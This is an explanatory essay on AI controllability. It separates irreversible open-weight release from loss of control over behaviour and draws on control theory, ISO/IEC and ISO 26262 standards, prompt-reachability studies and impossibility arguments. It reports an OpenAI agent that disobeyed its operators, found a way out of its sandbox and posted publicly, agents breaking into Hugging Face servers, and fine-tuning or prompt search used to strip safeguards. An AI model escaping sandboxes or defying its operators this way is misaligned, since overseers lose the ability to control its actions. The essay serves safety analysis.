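# What it means for AI risks to be controllable, and how irreversible release differs from loss of control

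## What the question is and the terms it needs

In ordinary usage, an AI risk is "uncontrollable" when nobody can keep it in check. Writers on AI policy apply the word to two different situations. In one, a developer has published a model, so anyone can download it and nobody can recall the copies. In the other, an AI system acts in ways that people cannot direct or stop. The two can occur together, but neither requires the other, and some arguments about AI conflate them.

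Both situations are current concerns in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so outsiders will probably be able to run models as capable as today's closed ones within the year. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have also gone beyond what their operators authorised. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

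### Two cases

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone may download under a permissive licence. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests. To test what an attacker could do with it, the company also trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology, chemistry and hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that even these copies stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI also concedes there that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke anyone's access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was being downloaded over 3 million times a month.

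The other case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and used it only internally. Staff set it to work on a public contest in training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posting publicly. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, changed its training and monitoring, and later restored limited internal use.

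Whether gpt-oss-120b or the agent counts as uncontrollable depends on what control means. If it means that OpenAI can still decide who has the model, only gpt-oss-120b is uncontrollable. If it means that the people running a model can make it do as they say, only the agent is, because it did something its operators had forbidden and tried to block, and they stopped it only afterwards. Anyone running gpt-oss-120b can stop their copy by ending the process.

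Writers use "control" in both ways. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, addresses the first question when he warns that developers lose control once weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts guided, addresses the second question when it defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it.

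Confusion arises when irreversible release is treated as enough to establish loss of control. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that because published models are outside centralised control by design, nobody can permanently align them (keep them acting as people intend) against either human misuse or an AI turning against humans. The claim about misuse follows directly, since anyone can retrain a copy. The claim about AI turning against humans needs another step. No single party can guarantee how every copy will behave, but a copy that someone has retrained to hack on command is still under that person's control, and the objection is to who controls it. To show that an AI will escape everyone's control, one must also argue that some holder will produce such a system, carelessly or deliberately, and that it will be capable of escaping.

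That argument may succeed, but someone can fully accept irreversibility and still doubt it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state that nobody can close a model again after publishing it. Yet they leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, so they have a stake in the answer, and the lack of substantial evidence this early is weak reassurance. They at least keep the two questions separate and promise to add loss of control if the evidence changes.

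### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

In such a release, a developer mainly publishes a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and the weights determine what comes out. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains that training sets their values by running the model through many examples. gpt-oss-120b has about 116.8 billion weights, most taking up just over four bits each, and the file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

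Making that file takes far more computing power than using it. OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million hours of NVIDIA H100 chip time, while the finished model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. So a person who could never have built the model can copy it for almost nothing and run it fairly cheaply. But the file does nothing until somebody loads it onto a machine, and the very largest models still need a lot of hardware.

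With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the provider controls. Users send requests through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and receive only the outputs. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between complete secrecy and complete openness. For questions of control, the important distinction is between letting customers adjust a model through the provider's API and letting them download it, because until they can download it, every computation happens on the provider's machines.

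People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers withhold the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is more accurate. Companies also rent out access to open-weight models running in their own data centres. Such a company can cut off a customer, but the customer can then download the weights and run the model himself, so "hosted model" has to mean one that runs *only* on its provider's machines.

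Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. It takes much less skill and computing power than training from scratch. Developers fine-tune models to handle a minority language or draft legal documents, and other people use the same procedure to make a model stop refusing requests. Some providers also offer fine-tuning on models they host, and customers have used it to get around protections without downloading the weights. Unlike with downloaded weights, though, the provider can inspect the training data and turn the job down.

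A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from doing or assisting harm. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, mainly by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as a filter that reads each request and blocks the bad ones. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Trained refusals are part of the weights and take more work to remove, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can at best make them laborious to remove.

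Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is close to right for determined and skilled attackers, but it goes too far for everyone else because, as Bengio and colleagues note, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. The claim also leaves out the model's capabilities. Removing a refusal yields only what the model can actually do, which is why OpenAI tested how dangerous its own staff could make gpt-oss-120b rather than only counting refusals.

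A developer designs, builds or adapts a model, a deployer puts it into operation, and a user gives it tasks. One company usually both develops and deploys a hosted model, and can be called the "provider". With downloaded weights, these roles may be spread among different people, or one person at home may fine-tune the model, run it and type the requests. OpenAI called its document on gpt-oss a *model* card rather than a *system* card because others would build the systems and make their own decisions about keeping them safe.

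### The levers a provider has

A provider has four ways to keep control of a hosted model. It can monitor what people ask and what the model does, deny users access, update the model or its safeguards, and withdraw the model altogether.

Developers have used each of these measures in recent cases. Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI responded to the agent that posted to GitHub by pausing the model, retraining it, and then adding a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it.

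Publication changes each lever differently.

| Lever | Over a hosted model | The publisher's position after release | Who still has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can see requests and outputs | Sees nothing of private copies | Whoever runs the copy; a hosting company, for its own customers |
| Refusing users | The provider can check identities and close accounts | Cannot exclude anyone who has a copy | Download sites and hosting companies, each on its own service |
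| Updating | One change reaches every user | Can offer a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it | Each deployer |
| Withdrawing | The provider switches the model off | Can stop its own distribution; existing copies keep working | Each holder, for that holder's copies |

The third column leaves the publisher few options. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) points out that companies which host models know what they are running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. This works best for large models, which NTIA expects to depend more on commercial data centres than small ones do. Someone running a small model on a laptop has no hosting company that could monitor its use.

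The last column is easier to overlook. Tse and colleagues describe open release as moving the capacity for oversight from the original developer to the people downstream. "Moving" seems the right word, because a hospital that runs a downloaded model can log its use, restrict it to certain staff, replace it or shut it down. In a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA tell businesses to plan on doing this work and warn that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". However, someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has the same four options but no motive to use them.

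A provider's control over how its models are used can also hinder efforts to limit harm. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

### Access, behaviour and harm

The Hugging Face episode suggests a distinction among three things that somebody might control: who has the model (access), what the model does (behaviour), and how much harm results (harm).

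Control over access means deciding who can obtain the weights and run them. Publishing the weights ends this control, and a leak or theft can end it too. Meta restricted who could receive the weights of its LLaMA 1 model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode as proof that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

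Control over behaviour means being able to direct, change or halt a running system. Whoever operates a given copy has this control, if anyone does. Control over harm is wider than either, because it includes measures that don't act on the model. A company that makes DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a firm with offline backups can rebuild its systems after an attack without paying a ransom. These measures work the same way whether the attacker used a hosted model, a downloaded one or none at all. However, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence so far of how well such measures work against harms involving AI.

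People can keep one of the three kinds of control and lose another. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developers of these models have lost control over access, but the models do what their operators want, so the harm is severe without any failure of control over behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its agent's weights to itself throughout but lost control over the agent's behaviour for a time, and the known harm was slight.

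Even that harm was partly irreversible. OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries later cited the method. The model never left OpenAI's machines, but the text it had written did, and pausing the agent had no effect on those copies.

The division also helps explain some public disagreement. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that published models broaden defence and help people find and repair vulnerabilities, which is a claim about harm. Cappos's claim that the safeguards are meaningless is about behaviour and who gets to decide it. Both can be right, since a developer may have permanently lost access while the damage stays within bounds, because defenders hold the same models or because the models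 add little to what attackers already had. Whether the damage does stay within bounds depends on the particular models and harms, and can't be inferred from the weights being public.

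## When an AI system counts as controllable

Engineers gave "controllable" an exact meaning long before anyone applied the word to AI. Around 1960, the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system as controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. A system's state is what we need to know about it now to predict how it will respond later.

### Kalman's test on a rolling cart

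Take a cart that rolls along a straight track without friction. Two numbers make up its state, its position and its speed, and each second it moves by an amount equal to its speed. An operator can supply one input per second. In the usual notation,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $x_t$ is the state at second $t$ (position above, speed below) and $u_t$ is the operator's input. The matrix $A$ describes what the cart does when left alone, and the column $B$ describes which of the two numbers the input changes.

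Kalman's rank test counts the independent directions in which inputs can push the state. For the cart, the test uses a matrix with columns $B$ and $AB$, where $AB$ is the effect of an input one second after it arrives. If neither column is a multiple of the other, the matrix has rank 2 and the cart is controllable. For a state of $n$ numbers, the columns run from $B$ to $A^{n-1}B$, and the rank must be $n$ for the system to be controllable.

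Suppose the cart has a motor that changes its speed, so that $B$ is $(0,1)$. Then $AB$ is $(1,1)$, and the test matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's determinant is −1, and a nonzero determinant means full rank, so the cart passes the test. For example, to move the cart from rest at position 0 to rest at position 3, the operator adds 3 to its speed and subtracts 3 a second later.

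If the motor is removed and the operator can only shove the cart along the track, $B$ becomes $(1,0)$ and $AB$ is also $(1,0)$. The columns are identical, so the rank is 1 and the cart is not controllable, because no series of shoves can change its speed. The operator can still hold it in one place by pushing it back each second as far as it has rolled, but it will roll away as soon as he stops. Someone watching only the position would think the operator had full control. Control theorists call a system *output controllable* when inputs can bring the measured quantity to any value, even if they can't do so for the whole state. Research on language models mostly uses this weaker notion.

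Kalman paired controllability with observability, which is an operator's ability to work out the state from measurements over a finite time. From two readings of the cart's position, a second apart, the operator can also work out its speed. With only a speedometer, the operator can never work out where the cart is. (If the row $C$ describes what the operator measures, the test is to stack $C$ on $CA$ and check the rank again. $(1,0)$ over $(1,1)$ passes, while $(0,1)$ over $(0,1)$ fails.) So a cart with a motor and only a speedometer is controllable but not observable. Some inputs would bring it to position 3, but the operator can't tell which.

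Kalman's definition is too strict for AI in one respect, because it requires the power to put a system into every possible state, including dangerous ones, which nobody needs. It is too lenient in others, because a system can meet it even if the necessary inputs are impossibly large or the system does damage on the way to the target state.

Kalman's definition also doesn't specify who supplies the input. $B$ only records where an input enters the system. Whoever runs a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b supplies all of its inputs, so the copy could be fully controllable by that person under the definition. OpenAI supplies none, so in the terms of the cart example, OpenAI's $B$ is a column of zeros and the rank is 0. This is only an analogy, since a language model is not a linear system and nobody can run the rank test on one, but it shows that whether a model is controllable depends on who is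 trying to control it.

### The international standard

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, adapts the idea for AI. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. This requirement is much weaker than Kalman's. A system counts as controllable even if its controller can only switch it off and cannot steer it to any other state.

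ISO/IEC sets two conditions:

- The system can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it. These may be internal parameters or just characteristics that someone can observe from outside.
- The system can accept a controller's instructions and execute them, so that its state changes.

These are roughly looser forms of observability and controllability, and a system needs both. People must be able to tell what it is doing and get it to follow their commands, so neither complete obedience nor complete reporting is enough on its own.

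The specification also defines a *control point* as a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. In a *transfer of control*, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The transfer does not itself change what the system does. ISO/IEC says transfers should happen within reasonable limits of time and complexity, and warns that they may involve some uncertainty for both the system and the person. The *cost of control* is the time, energy and materials that an intervention uses, together with its side effects.

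A system is in an *out of control state* when it is unsafe and "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". ISO/IEC's examples of causes are interrupted communication, limited resources, security problems and "system defection", which presumably means a defect. An unsafe state is any state that isn't safe, including an uncertain one, so an operator who doesn't know what a system is doing has to treat it as unsafe.

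ISO/IEC notes that risk managers use "control" in another sense, which it sets aside. Its definition of a controller refers to an "authorized human or another external agent", and the introduction leaves open who or what is in charge. The controller must be external, however, because ISO/IEC holds that an AI system never controls itself.

### A chatbot, an agent and a downloaded model

A hosted chatbot easily meets both conditions. Anyone can read its replies, and after each reply it does nothing until somebody types. The user can control it through the message box and the stop button, and the provider has many more controls, including the hidden instructions that open each conversation. When the chatbot refuses a request, the user could complain that it won't follow his instructions, while the provider, who trained it to refuse, sees it working as intended. In this respect, the provider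 can control the system but the user can't.

The agent that posted to GitHub against OpenAI's instructions is harder to classify. OpenAI paused it, but only after it had disobeyed. ISO/IEC reserves "out of control" for a system that *cannot* receive or execute instructions. This agent could have complied, so under a literal reading it was never out of control, even while it was finding a way out of its sandbox. That seems wrong, and it suggests that ISO/IEC wrote the definition more for failures like a drone's broken radio link than for systems that receive an order and act on a different one.

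The first condition describes the problem better. Before OpenAI added a monitor for whole sequences of actions, the agent's individual steps may have been visible, but nobody could tell from them what it was doing in time to act. Long tasks also make control harder. Stopping an agent takes a moment, but a person who wants to take over halfway through must first work out what it has already done. After several days of unattended work, that could be a much larger job.

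Both conditions hold for whoever has a downloaded copy of a model, but neither holds for the publisher of that model with respect to that copy. The conditions hold more fully for the holder than for the customer of a hosted service, because the holder can also inspect the model's internal numbers as it runs. Release resembles the transfer of control that ISO/IEC describes, except that the publisher gives up no control it had over its own copy. OpenAI kept every control point on its copy of gpt-oss-120b, while each person who downloaded the model gained a new set of control points on a new copy.

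The word "authorized" also causes problems here. OpenAI's licence permits anyone to run gpt-oss-120b, so every downloader is arguably an authorised controller. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights is not authorised, so on the strict reading the stolen copy would have no controller, although the thief can direct it as easily as the developer could. ISO/IEC wrote for organisations that design and run their own systems, which can naturally take authorisation for granted. Anyone who uses the definition to discuss released or stolen weights has to separate the *ability* to intervene from the *right* to do so.

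### How far prompts can steer a language model

The ISO/IEC conditions concern whether somebody can intervene at all. A small group of researchers uses control theory to measure how precisely a user can steer a model by choosing the input. Their basic concept is the reachable set, which contains every output that some input can produce from a given starting point.

Soatto and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, called a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some opening text will almost certainly lead the model to produce that sentence within a limited number of steps. They counted only text like that found on the internet as meaningful. Excluding gibberish is a serious gap, because strings of gibberish can greatly change a model's behaviour.

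Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped that restriction. They treated the text so far as the state and the prompt as the input. Under the strict definition, a model is output controllable only if every possible string is reachable from every starting text. Nobody can check that, so they defined a statistical version. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of examples if, for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of them, some prompt of at most $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words) produces the desired output.

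To measure it, they used search algorithms to look for short strings which, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make the model choose a particular next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. With ten tokens or fewer, they could get the token that actually came next in the article at least 97% of the time ($k = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.03$), and any of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

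These are results about a single next token, from models that are now old and small. They are also lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. The mathematical part of the paper proves an upper limit on what is reachable, but only for one component of a model, a self-attention head. Even so, the last finding is important for safety. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that low likelihood doesn't guarantee that an output is out of reach, so developers can't rely on training a model to make an output very unlikely as a way to rule it out.

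A large reachable set gives the user more control and the provider less, because the provider wants some outputs to be unreachable for every user. A jailbreak demonstrates controllability in Kalman's sense. According to the same paper, the best search method of the time was one that other researchers had already used to make safety-trained models produce objectionable content.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested something closer to everyday use. Working at Apple and two universities, they built a toolkit that treats a model as a sealed box and estimates what ordinary requests can make it do. It separates three assumptions that people tend to make without noticing:

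- Some input will produce the desired output from the present starting point (reachability).
- Some input will do so from every starting point (controllability).
- The output follows the request, so that asking for more of something yields more of it (calibration).

The method is to sample. The user divides the possible outputs into $N$ bins, such as ten sentence lengths, sends the model $m$ randomly chosen requests and notes which bins turn up. If

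$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sample will have hit every bin that the requests reach with probability $p$ or more. For ten bins, with $p$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this comes to 104 requests. The formula needs no knowledge of the model's workings. The user then repeats the exercise from many different opening messages and keeps only the bins that are reachable from nearly all of them. Suppose there are four possible openings, and sentences of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words are each reachable from three of the four. Those lengths then form the controllable set for anyone willing to tolerate failure from a quarter of openings.

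In the main language experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and let them try again for up to five turns. After each attempt, they told the model the requested formality, the formality of its story and whether the story was too formal or too informal. They accepted errors of up to 0.1. Without worked examples in the request, none of the models was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B never did. The models often overshot the target, even though the feedback showed exactly how far off they were.

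Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage rose steadily with size, but the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random. Image generators had similar trouble. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best one, FLUX-s, had a median error of about 3.5 objects. The generators did even worse at placing an object in a chosen part of the picture. But Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request, so a model's score on one task is a poor predictor of its score on another.

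The two papers reach different results because they chose inputs differently. Bhargava and colleagues searched for any string that would produce a given output, however strange it looked, and found that nearly every output is reachable. Cheng and colleagues sampled requests an ordinary person might type, discarded outcomes too rare to matter, and found that simple requests often fail. A model can therefore be easy to subvert for an attacker who searches for unusual strings, yet hard for a customer to use precisely. Because the toolkit discards rare outcomes, it would miss an output that one request in a million triggers. Cheng and colleagues also state that their guarantees do not carry over to a different set of inputs, measurements or starting points. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the particular numbers may not apply to those.

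The tasks in the toolkit don't measure whether a person can stop a model. An operator can stop a chatbot by ending its process, even if the chatbot can't write at a formality of 0.6, and the OpenAI agent might well have scored highly on every task.

### Yampolskiy's car

Some writers deny that advanced AI could be controllable in any useful sense. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues for this view and distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car.

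| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no command, and stops at a gym because it believes a workout would do the passenger good |

The car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement of what is good for him with each row down the table. The passenger has full command in the top row, though he may die as a result, while the car is in charge in the bottom row, where he may be perfectly safe.

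Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement provides both human control and safety. People give contradictory, mistaken and sometimes malicious orders, so an AI that people control can do terrible things at their request. Handing the decisions to the AI removes that danger, but then people are no longer in control. He adds that if a random user can control an AI, "you are not controlling it". Anyone who publishes a model's weights is in that position with the copies other people hold.

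The first half of the argument is sound, and others accept it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that adopts the same four kinds, grants that control in the control theorist's sense isn't sufficient for safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves. The same is true of cars without any AI. This shows that control and safety are different properties, and that a controllable system in bad hands is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a system cannot have both to a high degree, which is what most people want when they ask for safe and controllable AI.

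To close that gap, Yampolskiy relies on a very high standard. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that safety cannot be partial where human extinction is possible. He concedes that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and leaves the cases in between, which include nearly every system in use today, for later work. For those systems, the two middle rows of the table look more like reasonable goals than failures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes this view. It relabels "aligned" control as intention-based, treats the choice between the middle kinds as a trade-off between safety and control, and sets the two extremes aside as unsuitable.

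Delegating a decision need not mean giving up control. A ship's captain who lets the helmsman steer is still in command if he can see the course and take the helm back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component at all times, because then no person or organisation would ever be in control of anything. According to the paper, control requires, among other things, a working control loop and subsystems whose goals fit the goals of the whole. On that account, the car that takes its passenger to the gym is a problem mainly if the passenger can't overrule it. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence would make overruling it impossible, or would persuade the passenger never to want to. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what such a system could do, and his four kinds of control are not evidence for it.

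Yampolskiy also quotes a short proof by Dustin Juliano that the *global* control problem has no solution. Solving it would require that no advanced AI anywhere escape human control. After a program is proved safe, someone could extract its code, remove the safety properties and distribute the result widely and irreversibly. An unsafe alternative would then exist, so the global problem would remain unsolved. The proof works if someone is able and willing to do this. But it doesn't involve a program resisting its operator, and by its standard a world is out of control when no single party governs every copy.

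### Whether a program can test for harm

A different argument for impossibility comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that there can be no perfect checking procedure, meaning one that examines an AI before it acts and lets it run if and only if it will not harm anyone.

The proof depends on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. In outline, if a perfect halting test existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. The test would be wrong about that program, so it could not be perfect.

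Alfonseca and colleagues connect harm to halting as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program on that input will harm humans.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T finishes. So it harms people exactly when T halts on I.
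4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would amount to a general test for halting. Turing proved that there is none, so Harm cannot exist either.

The proof so far concerns a checker that must handle every program, but a developer has only one AI to check. The extension to a single superintelligent machine rests on the assumption that the machine could simulate any program and that the world could present it with any input. Checking that machine in all circumstances would then be as hard as checking all programs, so a perfect checker would be impossible for it too.

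The mathematics is neither new nor disputed, but people disagree about what it implies. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to machine ethics, while noting that an algorithm could still answer correctly for *some* programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objected that press summaries were treating the proof as a refutation of AI safety research. CSER traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property. Engineers, however, deal with particular programs, and these can still be predictable, just as Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. For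 example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable.

CSER recognises that the assumption about simulating any program is meant to block this reply, so it challenges that assumption. A system may be able to run arbitrary programs in principle without ever doing so. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program by hand, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and this ability doesn't make their conduct unpredictable in principle. Developers could likewise build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and write it so that its properties are easier to prove.

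Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated a similar objection. They agree that formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, works for narrow classes of programs such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a system built to help with epidemics or climate change falls outside those classes, because it must be general and take in the whole state of the world. This is a claim about engineering, and the theorem does not support it. Whether a system can be both very capable and restricted enough to verify remains an open question.

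The published article also qualifies its result by allowing for approximate tests, with which the checker's error rate could at best be arbitrarily small but never zero. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, had no such passage. Its abstract called containment impossible, while the published abstract calls "total containment" impossible. An error rate close to zero would be excellent for almost any technology, but it would be less comforting if a single error could kill everyone. Anyone who thinks it could can still draw a gloomy conclusion from the theorem.

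The theorem has two further limits. First, it concerns a checker that must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A more cautious checker, which lets a program run only when it can prove the program safe, is consistent with the theorem, but it will be less useful because it will block many harmless programs. Second, the proof depends on programs that may run forever. One can find out whether a program will carry out a harmful instruction within its first million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps. This may be hopelessly impractical for a large AI system that interacts with people, since no laboratory can reproduce the world, but the obstacle is then the resources and realism the test requires rather than logic.

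The theorem also concerns prediction. It shows that nobody can always know in advance which runs will do harm, but not whether an operator can halt a run once harm appears. ISO/IEC's conditions require only the ability to halt it, so someone who can see what a system is doing and stop it has control in that sense without having predicted anything. OpenAI had this kind of control when it paused an agent whose behaviour had surprised it. Such control is of little use if the damage is complete before anyone notices.

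The impossibility argument still rules out a scanner that can take any AI system and determine, without ever making an error or declining to answer, whether it is harmless. CSER's reply also holds, but it shows only what is possible for systems designed to be verifiable, and today's leading models are not designed that way. Developers train them instead of writing them line by line, and CSER grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk. Its suggestion that an AI need not run arbitrary subroutines also fits current systems poorly. The agents of 2026 routinely write and run new programs, which is much of what makes them useful.

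A developer can still restrict such an agent from outside by limiting how long it runs, which machines it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. It is much easier to guarantee that these limits will hold than to guarantee how the model will behave in general, although the agent that escaped its sandbox shows that the limits must be well built. The guarantees also hold only while whoever runs the agent keeps the limits in place.

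## When a risk counts as controllable

Someone who can stop a machine at any moment may still be unable to prevent people from doing harm with it. ISO/IEC therefore separates two meanings of "control", both found in an earlier report on AI and functional safety. Controlling *equipment* means making a machine behave as its controller wants. Controlling *risk* means assessing a risk, taking measures to reduce it, and assessing it again. ISO/IEC's two conditions for a controllable system, that a controller can see the system's state and change it, concern only the control of equipment.

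A risk is controllable when some named party has the means to keep it within a stated limit. Those means may have little to do with the AI system itself.

Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe a delivery driver who steals a truck and its goods by driving across the state line. The truck responds to him throughout, so the system is under control, but the company that owns it can no longer get its parcels delivered. A tracker or an insurance policy would have limited the company's loss without making the truck any more controllable.

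Nobody can steer or stop a blizzard, but people in a well-heated building can control the risk from one by keeping the temperature within two degrees of 20 °C while it passes. The heater has a maximum output, so they can do this only up to a certain severity of blizzard. Anyone who calls the building safe should be able to say how severe a blizzard the heater can handle.

### How carmakers rate controllability

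The car industry has quantified this idea. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers the electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles. Engineers who follow it identify how a system could malfunction on the road, then estimate how badly each malfunction could hurt someone (severity), how often cars are in situations where it would matter (exposure), and how likely people are to avoid the harm (controllability).

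Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) write in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions. If the headlights fail on a dark road, the driver can't restore them, but the rating measures whether he can still avoid a crash by braking and pulling over. Engineers also consider whether nearby road users could prevent the accident, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020).

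*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the names of the upper three of the four classes, and an explanatory annex to the standard gives the percentages.

| Class | Name | Share of drivers who could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

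*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) lists severity classes from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) and exposure classes from E0 (extremely unlikely) to E4 (highly probable). Together with controllability, these ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict the development and testing must be. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the standard's table to a sum of the three class numbers, where a total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

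Suppose a fault makes the power-steering motor turn the wheel by itself at motorway speed. A resulting crash could kill (S3), and people drive on motorways all the time (E4). Controllability depends on how hard the motor pulls. Nearly every driver can hold the wheel against a weak motor, but a strong one will overpower many.

| Class | S + E + C | Required level | Drivers who fail, per 1,000 such faults |
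|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B | At most 10 |
| C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C | 10 to 100 |
| C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D | More than 100 |

A carmaker can therefore lower the rating from ASIL D to ASIL B by fitting a weaker motor, without making the fault less common. The bottom row is also consistent with *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, which gives some self-steering failures as examples of ASIL D.

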